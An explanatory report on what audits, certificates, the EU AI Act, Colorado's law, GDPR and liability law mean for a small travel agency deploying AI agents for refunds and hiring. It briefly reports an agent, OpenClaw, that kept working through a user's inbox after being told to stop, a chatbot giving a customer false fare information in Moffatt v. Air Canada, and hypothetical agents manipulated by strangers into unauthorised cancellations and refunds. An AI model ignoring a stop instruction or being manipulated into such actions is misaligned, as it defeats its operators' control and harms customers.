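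The published results also make the tools look fairer than they are. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), said that many tools on the market fall below that line. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low one isn't itself a violation, but publishing it could help a rejected candidate sue. An employer may reasonably conclude that a fine of up to $1,500 a day for not publishing is the smaller risk.

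Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Many of the audits lacked demographic data on some applicants. Most showed no ratio below 0.8, but many of the tools could have fallen below that if the audits had counted the applicants with missing data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer must arrange the audit, but the vendor usually holds the software and its data. A travel agency that wanted its AI agent audited would be in the same position.

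Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's work up to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the published audits of 32 companies, where the city agency had found only one. When the staff placed test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the agency responsible.

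Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The city agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

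An exact criterion was not enough, because employers decided whether the law applied to them, and those with bad results had good reason not to publish. The agency's refund criterion would have the same weakness if the owner could privately decide which payments count as refunds.

### Certificates alleged to be fabricated

In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous group of former customers, accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance paperwork, of producing fake evidence for SOC 2 and other certificates. The group alleged in *Delve* that the company invented records of board meetings and tests that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports that the group examined were nearly identical.

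Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Inc. reported the company's explanation that the reports resembled one another because they used standard templates. Templates could well account for shared paragraphs about method, but not for minutes of meetings that nobody held, if that allegation is true.

Accountants had already warned that promises of "fast and easy" SOC work threatened its credibility, according to Journal of Accountancy. Buyers see only the finished report, which can look much the same whether the audit was careful or careless.

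A false certificate could also harm the companies that paid for it in good faith. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certificates may be liable, since they passed the assurances on to their own customers.

### When an untrue claim is unlawful

In the United States, a business can break the law by falsely claiming compliance, even if it had no duty to comply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, and it doesn't have to prove intent. A business also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. An owner who sincerely repeats a vendor's promise without evidence could therefore be breaking the law.

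The company accessiBe advertised an AI tool that it said could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. In a 2025 case, the FTC alleged that the tool failed on basic parts of a page, such as menus, headings and images. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million.

Another 2025 case shows how a test result can mislead. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general text, and that the company had trained the model only to classify academic writing. Workado accepted an order that requires it to have evidence for such claims in future. A travel agency would take a similar risk if it advertised its agent as "99 percent compliant" based on a vendor's score in simulated telecom support.

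The FTC would be unlikely to pursue a claim like "We care about fairness," which is too vague to test. But "Our agent never pays more than $200 without a manager's approval" is a statement of fact that the payment records could disprove. A true statement can also mislead. If the agency displayed its vendor's AIUC-1 badge beside its own refund policy, customers might think someone had tested the agent against that policy.

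The agency is safer with a dated and limited claim, such as: "From March to May 2026, we compared every refund above $200 with our managers' approvals and found no exceptions." It is less impressive than a promise of strict compliance, but the owner can support it with two spreadsheets. (False answers on an insurance application raise separate problems.)

### Whether imperfect audits are worth having

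The best argument for imperfect audits is that preparing for one changes what a firm does. The agency has to settle what counts as a refund and keep approval records that an outsider can check. Both help the agency even if the auditor is mediocre. Local Law 144 also had some effect on conduct. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York in order to comply.

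Critics reply that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it stops buyers from asking questions. A buyer with no certificate might insist on a demonstration. Gerchick and colleagues found that when Local Law 144 took effect, some news reports said companies would now have to prove their hiring software free of racial and gender bias, which the law did not require.

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat helps explain when each side is right. Duflo and colleagues (2013), whose work Wright and colleagues cite, studied factories that chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully,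 and their factories cut pollution.

Audits of AI agents mostly resemble the first arrangement, since the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. A buyer can't change that alone, but can do a little of the rechecking. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions an audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results. The travel agency's owner could compare those versions with the ones in the agency's log. If they don't match, the certificate covers a different agent from the one answering the agency's customers. The owner could also run a few split refund claims through the agent.

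## What regulators require of the deploying business

A business's duties under AI laws depend mainly on what it uses an agent for. The European Union's AI Act and a Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 require little of a firm whose agent refunds customers, and much more of one whose agent helps decide whom to hire. Suppose the travel agency does business in both places and needs a tour guide. After 200 people apply, the owner sets up a second agent on the vendor's website and types, "Rank the applicants, and reject anyone who has never led a tour." The second agent brings far more legal duties than the first, even though both run on the same product and take their rules from the same kind of text box.

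### Deployers and high-risk uses under the AI Act

Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the definition of a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The agency is therefore the deployer of both agents, even if it knows little about how they work. *Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition of a provider as one that develops an AI system or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The provider is normally the vendor.

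Most of the Act's demands concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. It can be used in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The list includes filtering job applications but not refunding travellers.

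The owner can't avoid the high-risk class by personally approving every rejection. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), the Commission's view is that a system stays in the high-risk class whether or not a person takes part in the decision. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, but according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy, this exemption never covers a system that profiles people. An agent that ranks applicants by their experience almost certainly profiles them. Having one agent summarise the applications and another rank them wouldn't help either, because the draft guidelines treat components that jointly influence such a decision as one system.

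The refund agent's classification is slightly less certain. It depends on the purpose the provider intends, which the Commission looks for in advertising as well as in the manual. Under the draft guidelines, a product is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A ban on those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or sales material promote them.

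A vendor that advertises its agent builder to every department of a business, including human resources, could fail this test. Read literally, the draft would then make the agency the deployer of a high-risk system even if its only agent issues refunds. That would be odd for a law meant to match duties to risk, and a regulator would more likely look at the particular agent than at the builder. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published them in May 2026 as a draft for comment.

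### What applies now and what comes later

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left most of the transparency rules on their original schedule.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The duty to promote AI literacy, in weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
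| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone uses, such as screening applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The literacy duty covers every deployer, including the business that deploys the refund agent. Article 4 originally required firms to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Firms must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. The new article still begins with an obligation on providers and deployers, although Cooley, a law firm, describes the duty as shifting to the Commission and the member states. Those bodies do have to support firms' efforts.

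Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, interprets the change as requiring businesses to document training but not to certify each employee's competence. The agency could reasonably start with an hour of training on what instructions typed into the text box can't guarantee, using the agent's transcripts as examples.

Article 50 contains the transparency duties. The most important one for the agency falls on the provider, which must design the system to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images and sound in a form that other software can detect. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published its guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began to apply.

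The agency should still check that customers see a notice, because it might itself count as a provider. It has put an agent into service under its own name, but it isn't clear whether typing three rules into a form amounts to developing an AI system. The notice should be fixed text in the chat window, because an agent told to introduce itself as an AI may occasionally fail to do so.

### Article 26 for a firm with only a prose policy

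From 2 December 2027, the business will have a longer list of duties for the screening agent. The table follows the text in the European Commission's *Article 26* and omits duties that apply only to public authorities, banks and the police.

| Duty | What the agency can do alone | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions for use | Compare its prose policy with them and limit who may use the agent | Instructions precise enough to follow, and settings that enforce them |
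| Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | Appoint a manager who has the time and the power to overrule the agent | A screen that shows each application beside its ranking, and a hold on rejections until the manager decides |
| Ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative | Choose the job description and any examples of past hires | A list of whatever else the software sends to the model |
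| Monitor the system, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities | Read a sample of rankings and look for patterns among the rejections | Warning signs to look for, a log and a contact who answers |
| Suspend use and report if following the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Go back to reading applications by hand | A switch that stops the agent from outside the conversation |
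| Keep automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months | Store copies | Logs that it can download before the vendor deletes them |
| Inform the people whom the decisions concern, and staff before using the system on them at work | Put a notice on the application page and tell staff | Very little |

A firm with only a written policy can write notices and appoint a manager, but it can't properly monitor the agent, keep its logs or stop it quickly unless the vendor has built features for this. Typing "stop" into the conversation doesn't reliably suspend an agent, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw kept working through her inbox after she told it to stop.

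Oversight is the duty that deployers are most likely to meet only on paper. Article 26 lets them decide how to organise their staff to carry out oversight, but the provider indicates the measures. If the provider indicates only that "a human should review outputs", the agency's manager may end up approving 200 rankings in an afternoon.

Deploying businesses must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so an agency whose vendor stores everything may have nothing to keep. The vendor has a similar duty for the logs it controls, so a record should exist somewhere. But the agency would have to ask for it, perhaps after a rejected applicant has already complained.

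Article 26 also doesn't require the agency to make the agent follow the agency's own rules. It requires the agency to follow the provider's instructions for use. Suppose the owner adds the rule "Don't mark anyone down for a career break", and the agent marks someone down for one anyway. If the agent was working within the provider's documented limits, the agency hasn't necessarily broken Article 26, although it may have broken discrimination law. The Act relies on the provider to design a sound system and on the deployer to monitor it and switch it off if necessary. This division is sensible if the provider's instructions are good, but if they are just a page of general cautions, the agency can follow them all and still not know whether its agent is fair.

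A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For a small firm the lower figure is the maximum, so an agency with a turnover of €3 million would risk at most €90,000.

These duties will not apply to some screening agents even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly on or after it. The exemption applies by type and model, so if the vendor had lawfully sold the product to one customer in November 2027, a firm that bought it a year later would also be exempt. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. The agency's own duties could therefore begin on the day its vendor makes such a change, even if the agency is unaware of it.

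The regulation doesn't specify whether a new language model counts as a significant change in design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the test as whether someone has "substantially modified" the system, but that term belongs to a different rule in the Act. A vendor that replaces its model every few months would struggle to argue that the design had stayed the same, though it might reply that the design always allowed for replacing the model.

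### When an instruction makes the business a provider

The agency could also take on the provider's duties, which are much heavier. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which this happens to a deployer:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

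The third way requires no engineering. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose AI system for a recruiting tool. The tool sends the system a job description, CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a new purpose, though it hasn't changed the underlying technology. The agency's owner may have become a provider in the same way by typing "Rank the applicants".

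A provider must manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. The 2026 regulation lets small firms use a simplified documentation form, but the agency would still be documenting a model it has never been able to inspect.

The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider now risks a fine if it doesn't. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor can therefore remove this duty with one sentence, though that sentence has to match its marketing if the vendor also wants to avoid being the provider.

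| How the vendor presents the product | Probable provider of the screening agent | What the vendor owes the agency under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| For screening applicants | Vendor | Instructions for use and the rest of a provider's duties |
| For any business task, without a consistent limit | Vendor, under the draft guidelines | The same |
| For customer service, with nothing about high-risk uses | Agency | Documentation, known failures and access for testing |
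| For customer service, with a clear ban on high-risk uses | Agency | No help under Article 25(2) |

The last row is the worst for the agency, which would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to perform them. The second row is little better in practice, because a vendor that never thought of its product as high-risk won't have done the required work, and the agency would be using a system that doesn't comply.

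Many ordinary uses are harder to classify. Schnurr gives the example of human resources staff who rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare skills. If that changed the system's purpose, a great many firms would become providers, which Schnurr thinks could defeat the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Microsoft, which sells such assistants, is a member of CERRE and was among the companies that gave the series support or input, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions. There is a case for a lower threshold, since a candidate can lose the job because a summary omits their best qualification, just as they can because of a low ranking.

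A firm that buys a hiring product can become its provider by substantially modifying it. In another of Schnurr's cases, a retailer starts using a tool for screening outside applicants to decide internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of candidates' videos. Together, these changes are likely to count as a substantial modification. If the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's own settings, it is unclear whether that counts, because the risks may change even though the code and training data don't.

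Who has to repeat a conformity assessment depends largely on which changes the vendor foresaw in the original. Schnurr points out that vendors can influence this by choosing how broadly to define the assessment. The choice is difficult for a product that takes instructions in ordinary language, because the vendor would have to anticipate an enormous range of edits or forbid most of them. For example, "Prefer recent graduates" is as easy to type as "Prefer people with recent guiding experience", but it could disadvantage older applicants.

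An agent could also enter a high-risk area without being told to. Suppose the owner connects the refund agent to the office inbox and tells it to answer routine mail. A job application arrives, and the agent replies that the post requires experience. Nobody decided to use the agent for hiring, and Schnurr considers Article 25 badly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article. Meanwhile, the owner can have applications sent to an address the agent can't read, which is safer than adding another instruction to the prompt.

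### Colorado's rules on consequential decisions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It replaces a broader law from 2024 and drops that law's requirements for risk management and impact assessments. The remaining duties are mostly to tell people about automated decisions and let them ask for a review.

The law covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. This means that its output is more than a minor factor and affects the result, for instance by ranking people. Consequential decisions concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. Travel refunds fall outside these areas, and the law also excludes routine work such as customer service triage. The screening agent is covered, and the agency would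 have four main duties:

- **Before using the agent:** give applicants a clear notice, for which a prominent link near the application form is enough.
- **Within 30 days of a rejection:** explain in plain language what the agency decided, what part the agent played and what rights the applicant has.
- **On request:** explain how to correct wrong personal data, and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".
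- **For three years:** keep the records needed to show that it complied.

The owner can write the notice without help. The explanation is harder, because applicants may ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the kinds and sources of data it used. The agency only has to supply the details the developer has given it. It should also check how long its vendor keeps logs, since the vendor could meet the AI Act's six-month minimum and still delete them long before Colorado's three-year retention period ends.

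The law requires a human reviewer to have training and the authority to overrule the decision, and to consider the original evidence rather than simply default to the agent's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". With a language model, nobody may know those factors, so the agency may have only the prompt and the application to show the reviewer. The reviewer could still give the applicant a real second decision by setting the ranking aside and reading the application afresh.

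Developers must give deployers a description of the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data used in training, as well as instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also report material updates, meaning changes they know or should know are likely to affect the tool's results in its intended use. These include changes to the model or default settings, but not routine maintenance. The screening agent's vendor would therefore be required to give notice of a model change, which was previously voluntary.

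The notice may still come too late to be useful. A developer has to send it "within a reasonable time", which could be after the new version has begun ranking applicants. The law gives the agency no right to test the new version first or to stay on the old one. The company that trained the underlying model may not have to send notice, because the law doesn't treat a firm as a developer if its component ends up in a hiring tool without the firm's actual knowledge.

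Colorado and the EU treat a firm that repurposes a general product very differently. In the EU, an agency that tells a customer-service AI agent to rank applicants may become the provider, which would give a small firm duties it probably can't perform. In Colorado, a firm that adapts a tool only for its own internal use isn't a developer, so the agency remains a deployer. The vendor owes documentation only for uses that it marketed, configured or contracted for, so there may be nobody with a duty to inform the agency. Because the agency can pass on to applicants only what it has, a rejected applicant gets a less detailed explanation than in the EU.

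### Colorado's exemption for chat tools

The law exempts technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, answer questions, make recommendations or generate other content. The exemption applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the tool for use in a consequential decision, and if an acceptable-use policy prohibits using the tool's content in such a decision.

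The first condition depends on what people at both the vendor and the deploying business have done. Suppose the agency puts a chat tool on its careers page to answer questions about the job. If the tool answers an applicant's question about the hours, the exemption should apply. If the owner then adds the instruction "Tell anyone without a driving licence that they can't apply", the owner has configured the tool to turn people away, and no policy can restore the exemption.

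The second condition requires only a written acceptable-use policy. The law doesn't specify who must write it, and the exemption doesn't require anyone to enforce it. A vendor can meet the condition with a paragraph that few customers will read.

A practical argument for the exemption is that, without it, a shop might have to post legal notices about a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, in case somebody uses its answers for something serious. The written ban also gives a business fair warning, but the warning mainly protects the vendor. If the agency's owner uses the chat tool for hiring anyway, the agency loses the exemption, and the vendor can point to the sentence that prohibited this use.

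The exemption fits agents less well than chatbots because it describes tools that produce information and content, not tools that act. An agent that answers an applicant's questions and then marks the application "rejected" through a tool call goes beyond that description. The refund agent also acts, but it doesn't need the exemption because a refund isn't a consequential decision.

### Enforcement and the lawsuit in Colorado

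Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. If the attorney general thinks a business can correct a violation, the business gets 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This opportunity ends in 2030. Rejected applicants can't sue over a missing notice, but they can still sue under existing discrimination law, to which the act adds rules on fault and indemnities.

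The legislature seems to expect little enforcement work. It set aside $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the attorney general's department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York's experience with its hiring law suggests that a duty to publish or notify achieves little if nobody checks compliance.

A lawsuit may delay the law. The AI developer xAI sued to block the 2024 version, and the federal court temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing that law or its replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, written after the governor signed the new law in May 2026, says xAI had until 11 June to request a preliminary injunction. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the court grants an injunction, the law may not take effect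 on 1 January. The order applies only to the attorney general, so it doesn't prevent an applicant from suing for discrimination.

The attorney general must also adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. Further rules may clarify what "materially influence" means. The statute requires public notice and at least one hearing first, but it doesn't give businesses any time to adjust to the final rules before the duties begin.

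### Duties under data protection law

The refund agent handles personal data in almost every conversation, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to it now. The agency is the controller, because it decides why and how to use its customers' data. The vendor is usually a processor, which handles the data on the agency's behalf under a written contract. As controller, the agency has to choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees, protect the data and be able to show that it complies with the GDPR. A vendor that uses the agency's transcripts for its own purposes may become a controller of that data too.

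These duties give legal weight to rules the owner wrote for business reasons. If the agent skips the identity check and shows a stranger someone's itinerary, the agency has a data breach, which it may have to report to the authorities. The hardship rule encourages customers to mention illness, and the GDPR has stricter conditions for health data. The owner should therefore decide what the agent may ask for and how long the agency keeps the answers.

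The GDPR also restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based solely on automated processing. An agent that rejects job applicants by itself probably makes such decisions. Where the law permits these decisions, applicants generally have the right to human intervention and to contest the result. The rule would still apply if a manager approved each of the agent's rankings without reading it.

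Before using a high-risk system, a firm may need to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and how to reduce them. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's documentation for this, which is another reason to request it early. The 2026 regulation also lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. They must tightly limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. The agency could use this provision to check whether its screening agent treats groups differently, but the provision doesn't require the check.

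### Official guidance on AI agents

The AI Act sets no separate duties for agents. The July regulation lists agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies" in a set of codes for certification bodies, and it requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 25 and 26. Those guidelines could clarify whether a customer's prompt changes a system's purpose, and who is responsible when an agent takes on hiring tasks outside its intended use.

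Authorities elsewhere have started with general principles. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI, advising organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach and to keep people accountable for what it does. In the same month, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in a report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or deploy. But a twelve-person agency can limit an agent's tools only as far as its vendor's settings allow.

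## Liability to people harmed by an agent

A regulator can fine the travel agency, but a fine doesn't repay a customer who has lost money. The customer has to claim from the agency or one of its suppliers. The agency is easier to claim from, because the customer knows its name and has a contract with it.

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent whether a $600 walking tour is refundable. The agent replies that it is, up to the day before departure. The customer books, cancels a week ahead and asks for the money. The owner refuses, because the agency never refunds walking tours and the agent had that rule in its prompt. The law differs between countries, but the customer can usually try four routes:

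| Route | What the customer has to show | How it applies to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The firm made a promise as part of the deal | The agency promised that the tour was refundable |
| Negligent misstatement | The firm carelessly gave false information, and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money | The customer booked because of the agent's answer |
| Negligence | The firm had a duty to take care, failed to do so and caused harm | More useful when the agent does something, such as letting a stranger cancel a booking |
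| Consumer law | The firm misled a consumer or denied a right that the law guarantees | The agent's answer was misleading, whether or not anyone was careless |

The first two routes can lead to different sums. In contract, the customer gets the $600 the agent promised. A claim for misstatement compensates only for the loss caused by believing the agent, so a customer who would have booked the tour anyway may get nothing.

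Ordinary negligence is often the weakest basis for claiming a purely financial loss, because courts in many countries restrict such claims. But a business that sells a service usually has a contractual duty to perform it with reasonable care, so a paying customer can make much the same claim under the contract.

Consumer law can override the agency's rules. In the European Union, a traveller generally has a right to a full refund if the organiser cancels a package holiday. If the agent refuses the refund because the owner told it never to refund packages, the agency still owes the money.

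An agent can break a rule without giving anyone outside the agency a legal claim. If it pays a customer $900 without approval, only the agency loses anything.

### An instruction the customer never saw

The owner's best evidence in the walking-tour dispute seems to be the prompt, which contained the correct rule, but such evidence rarely defeats a claim like this one. Courts generally interpret a promise as a reasonable customer would have understood it, and this customer saw only the agent's reply.

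If a travel agency puts a clerk behind a counter, the doctrine of apparent authority usually binds the agency to the clerk's ordinary deals, even if the owner has privately forbidden them. The doctrine is awkward to apply to software because software isn't a legal person, but a court can reach the same result by treating the software's messages as the firm's own.

In a claim for misstatement, the private rule may even help the customer, because it proves the agency knew the right answer while its website gave a wrong one.

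The rule matters more if the customer knew about it. If a fixed notice beside the chat window states that any refund above $200 needs a manager's written confirmation, a customer who relies on the agent's promise of a $900 refund has a weaker case. Showing customers the limit can therefore give the owner more legal protection than repeating it in the prompt, although a notice in small print may not bind a consumer.

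A customer also usually can't profit from an obvious mistake. If someone persuades the agent to sell a $5,000 cruise for $5, many courts would refuse to enforce the sale because the buyer must have known that something was wrong. A customer who lies about a manager's approval has no stronger claim. The walking-tour customer did neither, and a refundable tour is an ordinary offer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

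In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for a wrong answer about bereavement fares from the chatbot on its website.

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

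Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about CA$1,640 and applied for the reduction within a week of the death. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and promised to update it, but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean, in Rivers's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission".

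Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers found that the airline owed a duty because Moffatt was its customer. The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat.

The airline was liable despite the link to the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust one part of the website more than another, or check one part against another. Rivers accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full fare.

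The tribunal awarded CA$650.88 for the difference in fares. With interest and fees, the total came to CA$812.02. (Two $10 slips in the tribunal's arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind any court. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases to follow.

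Other courts will probably agree with the result because it required little new law. Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Rivers needed only the familiar rule that a business must take care over what it tells customers, not a new theory of machine responsibility.

Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. *Moffatt* doesn't settle the point that matters most to a firm with a prose policy, which is whether a business could show reasonable care by proving that it wrote a correct instruction, tested it and fixed errors promptly.

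The Moffatt decision also leaves open what effect contract terms have. Air Canada relied on its tariff, which contains its conditions of carriage, but didn't submit the relevant part. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a reply to Hedley, Low (2024) asked whether such a term would be enforceable against a consumer at all.

The chatbot in *Moffatt* only gave information. An agent can also cancel a booking or send money, and a firm that gave it the tools to do so will find it harder to argue that it had nothing to do with the result.

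A US court ruled for the AI company in 2025, on very different facts. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, discussed in *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), ChatGPT gave a journalist false information, and the journalist recognised within about an hour and a half that it was false. The Georgia court rejected the defamation claim without a trial. Moffatt, by contrast, believed the answer and spent money because of it. *Walters* also concerned the developer of a general chatbot, so it is of little help to a travel agency whose customers ask its agent about the agency's own refund policy.

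### California bars one defence

California now bars the argument that Rivers thought Air Canada was making. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code and has applied since 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The ban applies equally to the travel agency, its vendor and the model developer.

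The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It doesn't make anyone liable, so a claimant still has to prove negligence or another ground for the claim. Under California's general rule, proving negligence means showing a lack of "ordinary care or skill".

A defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the blame. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's analysis (2025).

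Suppose a stranger persuades the agency's agent to cancel a traveller's booking. The owner can't defend against the traveller's claim by arguing that the agent acted by itself, but can argue that a faulty update from the vendor was to blame. Proving that would require a log of the versions in use.

An owner's argument that "I told it not to" is harder to classify. If the owner offers it as a complete excuse, it amounts to the forbidden defence, because the owner is arguing that the agent departed from its instructions by itself. But it should be admissible as evidence that the owner took care. The section doesn't mention written instructions, so courts will have to decide how to separate the two arguments.

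### Whether a written instruction is reasonable care

Suppose the stranger cancels a $900 hotel booking and has the agent send the refund to the stranger's card. The prompt contains the $200 limit and the identity rule. The vendor's product also has a field for a refund limit, which would have held the payment for a manager if the owner had filled it in, but the owner left it blank.

Was it reasonable to rely on the prompt? US lawyers often approach such questions with a formula from the judge Learned Hand, who set it out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A business is careless if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

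```
B < P × L

B = burden of the precaution
P = probability of the harm without it
L = size of the loss
```

If this fraud would otherwise succeed five times a year and cost a traveller $900 each time, the expected loss is $4,500 a year. Typing 200 into the field takes a minute and creates no new approval work, because the owner's written rule already requires a manager to approve the same refunds. If a better model reduced the fraud to one case in ten years, the expected loss would fall to $90 a year, but leaving the field blank would still be hard to defend.

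The answer changes if the product has no such field and the alternative is for a manager to approve all 10,000 refunds a year by hand. At two minutes each and $30 an hour, that would cost about $10,000, more than the expected loss, so relying on the prompt looks more reasonable. But a court would also ask about cheaper precautions. An obvious one is to have the payment system send refunds only to the card that paid for the booking, so that the stranger would get nothing.

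Courts treat the formula as a guide because they can rarely fill in the numbers with confidence. They also look at what similar businesses do. If most small firms rely on prompts alone, that helps the agency, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand and the other judges still held these owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. A refund-limit field that nobody fills in is a fairly close parallel.

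The owner's written policy can count in the agency's favour in such a case because it shows that the owner recognised the danger and gave a clear instruction. The evidence is stronger if the agency can also produce the dated wording, the test results and a record of what it did after each failure.

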